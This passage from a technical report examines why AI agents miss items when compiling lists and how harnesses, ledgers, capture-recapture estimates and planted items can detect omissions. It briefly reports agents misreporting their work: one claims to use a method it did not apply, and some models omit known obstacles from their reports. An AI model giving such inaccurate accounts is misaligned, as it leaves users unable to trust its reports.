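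Having subagents judge the entries added almost ten points to Codex's score. Both systems use the same model, but the one by Lumer and colleagues can make far more model calls, which may explain part of the gain. Their system scored above 86% at every length up to 64,000 tokens, but between 53% and 80% on longer texts. There were about 15 questions at each length. On questions with a numerical answer, it averaged 69%. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of GPT-5, its overall score rose to 89.8%.

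*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) is the study most critical of this approach. Kimi K2 scored 86.6% on OOLONG questions when it read the text directly and 60.0% as a recursive language model. When its calls on pieces of the text could make further calls, its score fell to 55.0%. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0% reading directly and 42.1% as a recursive language model, but Wang found that it had reached the right answers when reading directly and lost all its points for giving long explanations in the wrong format. The comparison is therefore weak evidence on whether the method helped it.

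Wang tested only 20 questions per setup, once each, on texts of 1,000 to 65,000 tokens. Some of these lengths are in the range where Zhang and colleagues also found no benefit. Still, the study suggests that a model that can accurately read a moderately long text may do worse if it has to use code to read it. The recursive method is also much slower. DeepSeek V3.2 took 3.6 seconds to find a single planted fact by direct reading and 89.3 seconds with the recursive method, and its accuracy fell from 100% to 85%.

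Some of these problems may occur because the models weren't trained for the method. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, trained a small Qwen model on short tasks and tested it on longer ones, such as OOLONG texts eight times as long. As a recursive language model, it did about as well on the long tasks as on the short ones. The same model without a harness often scored higher in training but lower on the long tasks.

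The study also tested a harness that could run code but not call a model on pieces of the input. It handled longer inputs well if a program could solve the task, but struggled on OOLONG. A third harness was a coding agent with ordinary subagents. On short texts, it learned habits that failed with more data, such as reading a fixed portion of the data or writing out long lists by hand.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a 27-billion-parameter model, RLM-27B, for the recursive method. It outperformed the untrained model in the same harness by 26.9% on average across difficult long-context tests, using about half as many tokens.

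### Filters that the agent can undo

Having a model read every document in a collection of millions may cost too much. DFA (disambiguation, filtering and aggregation), a system that Zhu and colleagues published in February 2026, first narrows the collection with code and then has a model judge what remains.

The system first asks clarification questions to resolve any ambiguities it finds in the request. It then filters the chunks over several rounds, choosing among tools such as exact and approximate text matching. After each round, it saves a snapshot of the remaining chunks and keeps the ones it removed, so it can go back if a filter was too strict. Finally, a model reads the remaining chunks in batches, decides which items qualify and merges different mentions of the same item.

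To answer the question about papers in the legal domain, the system first filtered for words such as "legal" and "law", then adjusted the filter and found all the evidence.

The researchers' test, AGGBench, has 362 questions about 45 research papers, such as how many datasets the papers use for a particular purpose. The largest answer has 29 items. To build the reference answers, a language model first checked every chunk against every question, and people then reviewed the chunks it hadn't ruled out. Any evidence the model wrongly ruled out would therefore be missing from the reference answers.

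The smaller version of the test contains only the 45 papers. With GPT-4o-mini, DFA retrieved 62% of the chunks with relevant evidence, compared with 10% for the next best system. Its counts were off by an average of 2.7 items, compared with 3.5 for the next best system.

The larger version adds unrelated documents and drops some of the questions, leaving 178 relevant chunks among 16,294, or about 1%. Here DFA's retrieval with GPT-4o-mini fell to 21%. The other models retrieved more, but their median errors in the count were larger:

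| Model running DFA | Relevant chunks retrieved | Median error in the count |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 21% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 48% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49% | 75% |

Even the best of these missed half the evidence. Gemini 3 Flash had a slightly lower average error than GPT-4o-mini (2.9 items against 3.2), but the larger median errors suggest that the judging and merging steps also went wrong. Zhu and colleagues traced about 15% of the wrong answers to incorrect settings for the filtering tools, and about 5% to repeating the same call.

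### How items still get lost

A program can have the same kinds of limits as a search tool. In one run by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5 had to search 1,000 documents for the winner of a beauty pageant. It wrote a search function that stopped after five matches per keyword. That was enough to find the winner, but a program that collected items for a list this way would return at most five per keyword.

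The loop in the online shop task treats any page with fewer than 100 products as the last one, so it would stop after the first page if the shop's software allowed at most 50 products per page. The bridge program avoids this problem by following the source's own marker for the next page. The shop program also skips any product whose stock or threshold is missing. This is sensible, but the user won't learn about those products unless the program lists them separately.

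*LCM* (2026) describes a way to avoid mistakes in loops that call a model on each item. The model specifies a file, an instruction and an output format, and the harness runs the instruction on every item in the file. The model can still give a bad instruction or choose the wrong file, but it can't write a loop that ends too early.

Filters can fail because the model misunderstands the data. In a test on the first ten lines of an OOLONG file, Qwen3-Coder's code treated part of the instructions at the top as one of the questions and classified it. Printing a few results, as the model did here, can reveal such errors before the program runs on the whole file.

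A model that sees only three example rows or a shortened printout may answer as if that were all the data. Lumer and colleagues note that in a few runs, mostly with longer texts, the lead agent answered directly instead of starting subagents, although elsewhere they write that every run used a script. In one of Wang's tests, DeepSeek V3.2 was supposed to find the "magic numbers" in a text but instead listed numbers from nuclear physics, which must have come from its training.

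A model can also change data by mistake when it retypes them. The agent on LOCA-bench that recorded the wrong vibration value made the error while typing the figures into its own program. If the program had read the figures directly from the query result, the model would not have had to copy them.

Even a finished list may not reach the user. Qwen3-Coder's code built a list of 8,515 pairs, but when the model tried to return the variable, the harness didn't accept the answer. The model checked the list, rebuilt it several times with new model calls, and finally wrote its own answer, which was wrong. A harness that delivered the stored list would have prevented this, though not any mistakes in classifying the questions.

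## How can one detect that items are missing?

A harness that keeps an agent's records outside the context window can check the final answer against them. If the source reports how many items exist, a short program can check whether any are missing. If nobody knows the total, one has to estimate it by comparing several runs, planting test items or sampling what the agent rejected.

### When the total is known

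Suppose the road agency's database reports 400 bridges, and the agent has read the articles on 160 of them. Every bridge should then fall into exactly one group:

reported total = accepted + rejected + failed + not yet read

400 = 48 + 112 + 0 + 240

If the two totals differ, the agent has lost or duplicated items. The totals must count distinct identifiers rather than rows, because 400 rows in which ten bridges appear twice cover only 390 bridges.

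A list shorter than the total reported by the source suggests that the agent missed items, provided the total counts the same things as the list. A database may count records instead of distinct items, and a search engine's total may be only a rough estimate. Matching counts can also hide an error if the agent omitted one item and included a wrong one. If the source can supply all its identifiers, code can find the ones missing from the agent's list.

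To fill in the equation, the harness needs a ledger, a record kept outside the model of each item's identifier, source and processing status:

| Identifier | Source | Status | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-017 | Register, page 1 | Read | Opened 1963, accepted |
| B-018 | Register, page 1 | Read | Opened 1971, rejected |
| B-019 | Register, page 1 | Failed | Article didn't load after three attempts |
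| B-020 | Register, page 1 | Not read | |

The harness adds a row when a candidate first appears, before the model has read anything about it, and changes that row's status only when a call returns a valid result. Before the harness releases the answer, its code compares the number of identifiers with the reported total and looks for rows without a final status. It then confirms that the answer contains every accepted bridge exactly once and nothing else, which catches rows that the model dropped while copying the list. If a check fails, the harness can send the unfinished rows back to the agent or attach them to the answer.

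*Incremental Open-Ended Deep Research with Structured Harness* (Chen and Bao, 2026) describes a system that keeps research reports up to date using something close to a ledger. The system stores the address, title, full text and time of last update of every source a report uses. When the report is due for an update, it fetches each page again and compares it with the stored copy. If the similarity is below 0.9, a language model works out what has changed.

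The system doesn't check for completeness, but the same method could reveal that a register has gained entries since the agent read it. The threshold would have to be much stricter, because one new row on a long page leaves the old and new versions more than 90% alike.

A ledger can't show that a candidate is missing if no search found it. If the register omits some bridges, the list can be too short even when every row is complete.

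### Signs of a sample

Some partial lists show signs of being incomplete, either in their text or in the agent's log:

| Sign | What to check |
|---|---|
| Words such as "representative", "notable" or "and others" | Whether the user asked for examples |
| A round number of items, such as 50 or 100 | Whether a prompt or tool sets a limit there |
| As many items as one page or search can return | Whether there is another page |
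| A list that ends partway through the alphabet or the period | Whether the agent read the later part of the source |
| A category with no items at all | Whether any search covered it |
| A cursor that the agent never used | What the next page contains |
| An error followed by an empty result | Which items the failed call should have returned |

The last sign often comes from code that swallows errors, meaning it catches them and continues running. A failed search then looks the same as one that found nothing. The ledger avoids this by giving failures their own status.

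Code can check for most of these signs with little computation. None of them proves that items are missing, since a complete list of US states also has exactly 50 entries. A list with none of these signs may still be incomplete, because an agent that never searched for server processors leaves no failed call or unread page.

### Estimating the total from two runs

If no source gives a total, two independent runs can provide an estimate. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) traces the method to Petersen, who devised it in 1896 to estimate how many fish were migrating into a Danish fjord, and to Lincoln, who arrived at it independently in 1930 for waterfowl. It works whenever at least two searchers look for the same limited set of things.

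Biologists catch some fish, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. If 40% of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about 40% of all the fish. With lists, an item counts as marked if the first run found it. If the runs found n1 and n2 items and have m in common, the estimated total is:

N = n1 × n2 ÷ m

Suppose one run finds 300 bridges, another finds 280, and 240 are on both lists. The second run found 80% of the first run's bridges, so it probably found about 80% of all bridges:

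N = 300 × 280 ÷ 240 = 350

The combined list has 300 + 280 − 240 = 340 bridges, so about ten are missing from both. The standard error from chance alone is about four bridges, which gives a 95% range of roughly 3 to 17 missing.

Small overlaps make the estimate much less reliable. If runs of 20 and 15 items share three, the estimated total is 100, but it would be 75 if they shared four and 150 if they shared two. Webster and Kemp calculated the underlying distribution exactly and found that widely used estimates are often too small and that some published applications contain substantial errors.

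### Why the estimate is usually too low

The formula assumes that one run is no more likely to find an item if the other run found it. Agents usually violate this assumption, because all runs tend to find the famous bridges and miss the obscure ones.

Suppose there are really 400 bridges. Each run has a 90% chance of finding each of 320 well-known ones, but only a 10% chance for each of 80 obscure ones. On average, each run finds 296 bridges and the two share 260:

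N = 296 × 296 ÷ 260 ≈ 337

The combined list has 332 bridges, so the estimate suggests that five are missing, but 68 actually are. The large overlap comes almost entirely from the well-known bridges. A bridge that neither run can find, for example because it appears only in a paper archive, has no effect on the estimate.

Running the same prompt twice with the same search engine is therefore a weak test. The runs should differ in ways that affect what they miss. One could start from an encyclopedia and the other from regional road records, or they could search in different languages. But both should cover the same territory. If one run covers the north and the other the south, they will find almost no items in common, and the formula will give a total that is far too high.

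Poor matching also inflates the estimate. If 12 of the 240 shared bridges have different names on the two lists and the harness fails to match them, m falls to 228 and the estimate rises to 368. Wrong entries also raise the estimate, since two runs rarely make the same mistake. The harness should merge duplicates and remove wrong entries before calculating the estimate.

Luggen et al. (2019), in *Non-Parametric Class Completeness Estimators for Collaborative Knowledge Graphs*, also applied these methods to Wikidata, a public database of facts compiled by volunteers. They used the volunteers' editing patterns to estimate how complete its categories are. The survey *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) reports that such estimates converged on the true number in five of the eight Wikidata categories tested, so the method can fail even with many contributors.

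### Estimates from more than two runs

Items that appear only once or twice across several runs are the most informative about what is missing. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025), which estimates how much language models know but haven't yet expressed, explains that these items were almost left out. If there are many of them, other items of the same kind were probably left out of every run.

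An estimator called Chao2 turns this into a number. If r runs find S different items, of which Q1 appear in exactly one run and Q2 in exactly two, then:

estimated total = S + (r − 1) ÷ r × Q1² ÷ (2 × Q2)

Suppose five runs find 340 bridges, 30 of them in only one run and 20 in exactly two. The formula adds 0.8 × 900 ÷ 40 = 18, for a total of 358. This total is, on average, a lower bound rather than a best guess. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses a closely related estimate and also treats it as the minimum number of items consistent with the sample.

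*Measuring Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries* (Żatuchin, 2026) shows how slowly repeated runs can approach a complete list. Żatuchin, whose company sells such audits, asked six models 50 questions such as "What is the best CRM for small businesses?" 15 times each and recorded which organizations they named. Ten runs typically recovered 93% to 95% of the organizations found across the 15 runs combined.

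That range doesn't account for organizations that none of the 15 runs named. For each of the five models without web search, at least 43 of the 50 questions still had an organization that appeared in only one run. When a model rechecked which names counted as organizations, the bottom of the range also fell from 93% to about 90%, so the apparent completeness depended partly on how Żatuchin extracted the names.

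Chao2 could also be misleading. For Sonar, the only model that searched the web, the median estimate implied that nothing was missing, although 64% of its questions had an organization that appeared only once. In 12 cases, exactly one organization appeared once and none appeared twice, and the version of the formula for that situation adds zero to the observed count.

Using different models helped more than one might expect from these figures. The six models together named a median of 38.5 organizations per question, of which 15 were named by only one model. The best single model covered 83% of the combined list. The questions asked for recommendations, not exhaustive lists, so the models had no reason to name every organization they could.

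Code should do these calculations, because an agent may not carry them out. In *Apodex Discovery* (2026), an agent was told to use capture-recapture, the general name for these methods, to estimate how many unique, high-value documents several sources held. The agent named the method in its report but instead scaled up the results of a small sample. It had already downloaded the fingerprints it needed to identify shared documents but did not use them.

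### Planting items to test the agent

Another way to estimate recall is to add items to the source material and count how many the agent finds. For example, the harness could put 60 invented bridges into a copy of the material, each with an opening date in the 1960s, and remove them from the list afterwards.

If the agent finds all 60, its miss rate is probably low but not necessarily zero. An agent that misses a share q of such items has a (1 − q)^60 chance of finding them all. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence:

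(1 − q)^60 = 0.05, so q ≈ 4.9%

The upper limit on the miss rate is roughly three divided by the number of planted items, here 3 ÷ 60 = 5%. If the agent also found 340 real bridges, it could still have missed about 17. Lowering the limit to 1% would require the harness to plant 299 items and the agent to find every one.

This limit applies to the real items only if they are no harder to find than the planted ones. An invented article with "opened in 1964" in its first sentence is a poor test for articles that mention the opening date in passing. The planted items should copy the wording, length and position of real ones, including the difficult ones.

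They should also be spread across the material. If the harness divides the text into 30 chunks and all 60 items are in three of them, finding every item gives little information about the other 27. Losing one chunk can remove many real bridges at once, but the calculation treats each miss as independent.

Planted items test only the steps that come after they are added, so planting them in pages the agent has already collected tests its reading but not its search. To test the search for a list of bridges, for example, a user can hold back some real bridges known from another source and see whether the agent finds them. This works best if they are chosen at random, since the bridges a user happens to know are probably among the better known.

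### Sampling what the agent rejected

When lawyers search a large collection of documents for evidence, they check for omissions by reviewing a random sample of the documents they set aside as irrelevant. An agent's user can do the same with rejected articles, chunks or database records.

Suppose the agent rejected 10,000 documents and a reviewer finds nothing relevant in a random sample of 300. By the same rule of three, up to about 1% of the rejected documents, or about 100, could still be relevant.

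How much it matters that up to 100 relevant documents were missed depends on how many the agent accepted. Its recall is at least 98% if it accepted 5,000, but could be as low as 55% if it accepted 120. To show that fewer than about ten relevant documents remain among the 10,000, the reviewer would have to check around 2,600 of them and find none relevant.

The limit holds only if the sample is random and the reviewer recognizes every relevant document in it. A program should draw the sample, since a model asked to pick rejected documents may choose obviously irrelevant ones. If the reviewer notices only 80% of relevant documents, the limit rises from 100 to about 125. One document can also contain several bridges, so 100 missed documents could mean more than 100 missing bridges.

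The sample must also come from everything the agent ruled out, including text that a keyword filter removed before a model saw it. This requires a system that keeps the chunks it filters out, such as the one by Zhu and colleagues. The test can't detect gaps in the search, because documents that the agent never collected aren't available to sample.

### Can a model check for omissions?

Models are considerably worse at judging whether a list is complete than at spotting wrong entries, although asking a model would be much simpler than other methods.

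In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The texts were poems, number sequences and proposed code changes from GitHub. The two versions together averaged only 5,000 tokens. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, averaged an F1 of 71.2%. It scored 95.4% on number sequences and 87.3% on poems, but 30.9% on code changes.

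Three of the models also had to find added lines, and their F1 scores were nearly 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code changes. Their scores for finding missing lines were 56.9% lower on average. The comparison isn't quite even, because the added lines came from *Harry Potter* and their content alone would have made them stand out in a poem.

Fu and colleagues suspect that a gap is hard to detect because it contains no text for the model's attention to focus on. When they put a marker wherever a line was missing, scores rose by 35.7% on average. They also found that models tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, so a list that is almost complete may be especially hard to check.

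All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are probably better at comparing two texts. There is still little reason to use a model for this task, because an ordinary file-comparison program finds every removed line in a fraction of a second, however long the texts are.

A reviewer of an agent's list usually has no complete original to compare it with. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, tested this harder case. They gave models lists of words with a certain meaning, based on the dictionary database WordNet. Some lists were unchanged, some had two wrong words added, and some had two correct words removed. The reviewer could propose removals and additions:

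| Reviewer | Wrong words caught | Missing words restored | Unsupported additions per unchanged list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86% | 15% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86% | 38% | 5.5 |

The largest model restored more of the missing words, but it also added more than five words to lists that needed none. Some of the added words may have been real synonyms that WordNet lacks.

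To rule out such disputes, the researchers used lists with a mechanical rule, such as all the words with a double letter among 15 given words. GPT-5.1 caught 94% of the wrong words and restored 64% of the missing ones, but it also proposed additions to 54% of the complete lists. Its success rate with missing words was therefore only about nine points above its false-alarm rate, a difference that could be due to chance.

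Having the model write a program worked far better. Small Qwen models had an F1 between 26% and 48% when they listed the words that met such a rule, but at least 98% when they wrote the rule as Python code and the code produced the list. Reasoning also worked for these short lists, raising GPT-5.1's F1 from 67% to 98% when the model wrote the lists itself, but the researchers don't report whether it helped with reviewing.

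Neither solution works for every list, because some conditions are hard to express as a rule. A reviewer, human or machine, also can't tell from a list alone whether it is complete. A list of 340 bridges, for example, looks the same whether the country has exactly those 340 or ten more. Chen and colleagues show that without a known total or some other proof of coverage, a reviewer who can't check every possible candidate can't certify that nothing is missing. Even a known total shows only that items are missing, and someone still has to find them.

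A model reviewer can do better if it has the source material and a more specific task. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested models that compare transcripts of medical consultations with AI-written notes on them. They made pairs of notes that differed in one fact and measured how often the reviewer gave the flawed note a lower score. Guessing would give 50%. Eight reviewer designs scored 79% to 94% when the flawed note had an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing.

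Having the model first list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each one appeared in the note helped detect omissions. Rewording the prompt or taking a vote among several answers didn't make the reviewers usable for this task.

The improvement was limited, and both methods still missed most of the notes with omissions. A system that checked each fact separately flagged 24.6% of them and gave false alarms on 2.7% of the complete notes. A single prompt that followed the same procedure flagged 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms.

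To check a list of bridges, a model could extract every candidate from a source page without seeing the agent's list, and code could then compare the two lists. The model would still have to recognize differently worded facts and names, but it wouldn't have to notice what is missing. The comparison would miss any bridge that both the model and the agent overlooked, so it makes sense to use a different model from the agent's or smaller chunks for the check.

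### Rules for when to stop

These checks come after the search, but an agent can also use some of them to decide whether to continue. It can, for example, define in advance what it must find. *Don't Stop Early* (Choubey, Huang et al., 2026) describes a Salesforce system that writes reports to prepare salespeople for customer meetings. Before each research step, an agent sets completion criteria. For a customer's organizational structure, it may have to find the relevant teams, the key roles, who reports to whom and who makes decisions. It then keeps searching until it judges that it has met the criteria.

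The researchers tested the system with GPT-4.1 on ten customers and graded the reports against a checklist of 124 questions, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | With completion criteria | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Average coverage score | 4.31 | 4.02 |
| Answers that scored at least 4 | 82.1% | 73.7% |
| Public search calls | 327 | 224 |
| Internal search calls | 90 | 64 |

Without the criteria, the agents made almost a third fewer public searches and their reports covered less. With only ten customers, the size of the effect is uncertain. The scores also measure how well a report answers a set of questions, not recall on a long list.

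For a list, code should be able to verify the criteria. The harness can check "read every page of the register and search each year from 1960 to 1969 in two other sources" against the ledger, but "find enough bridges" leaves the model to decide how many are enough.

Another approach is to watch whether searches still find anything new. Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (2026), in *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate*, built a controller that measures the novelty of each search:

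novelty = retrieved documents not seen before ÷ all documents retrieved by the search

If a search returns five documents and four of them have appeared before, the search's novelty is 20%. The controller also uses how much successive queries differ, how close they stay to the original question and, on one benchmark, how many of the question's criteria the agent has covered. A language model then decides whether the agent should continue, stop or try a substantially different query.

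The researchers tested seven agents on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions with a fixed document collection. On average, the controller saved 14 searches per question, and all seven agents found a larger share of the relevant documents. Some of the results were:

| Agent | Recall without controller | Recall with controller | Searches without | Searches with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCPM-Report | 18.6% | 30.5% | 14.4 | 18.2 |
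| Tongyi DeepResearch | 48.4% | 59.0% | 77.8 | 33.6 |
| WebWeaver | 64.9% | 67.2% | 75.0 | 50.7 |

AgentCPM-Report had tended to stop too early, and the controller made it search more. Tongyi DeepResearch found more with fewer than half the searches. The ability to change direction probably mattered here, since a rule that could only end the search would not have found more documents.

Yet even the best agent missed about a third of the relevant documents. Low novelty shows that the agent's current way of searching is turning up little new, which can happen long before it has found everything. The controller can also end the search too soon. On NeuCLIR, another benchmark, it halved the number of searches by the agent AgentCPM-Explore, and recall fell from 52.1% to 42.5%.

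An agent compiling a list should therefore change its sources or query language when a run of searches finds nothing new. It has better grounds to stop when several different kinds of search find nothing new and the ledger has no unfinished rows. If it can't reach that point within its budget, it should return a partial answer and say that it is partial.

### What an honest partial answer contains

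A useful disclosure gives the number of items found, the known or estimated total, and what the agent didn't read and why. For the agent that stopped after 160 articles, it could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Found | 48 bridges that opened in the 1960s |
| Candidates | 400, according to the road agency's register |
| Read | 160 articles |
| Not read | 240 articles (register entries 161 to 400) |
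| Reason | The agent reached its token limit |
| Estimated number still missing | About 72, if the unread articles are similar to the others |

The estimate applies the share of bridges that have qualified so far, 48 of 160 or 30%, to the 240 unread articles, which gives 72. If the agent had read the articles in random order, the 95% range would be about 50 to 94. If the register is in order of opening date, the first 160 entries are a very poor guide to the rest, and the agent should leave the estimate out.

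When the total is unknown, the agent should explain how it estimated it. After the two runs described earlier, it could report that it found 340 bridges and that the overlap between the runs suggests at least 350. If both runs used the same search engine, it should say so, because the true number may then be considerably higher.

Users need to know why items are missing to decide what to do next. If the agent ran out of tokens, the user can let it continue from where it stopped. If a website required a login, the user may be able to provide one. If the agent couldn't tell whether two names referred to the same bridge, someone has to decide.

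The harness should fill in these fields from the ledger. A model that writes them from memory may omit a failed search, just as OpenAI's newest models sometimes omitted known obstacles. The disclosure should also be in the same file as the list, for example as a status column in the table, with a row for every unread candidate. If someone copies the table into a spreadsheet, the rows for the 240 unread bridges are copied too.
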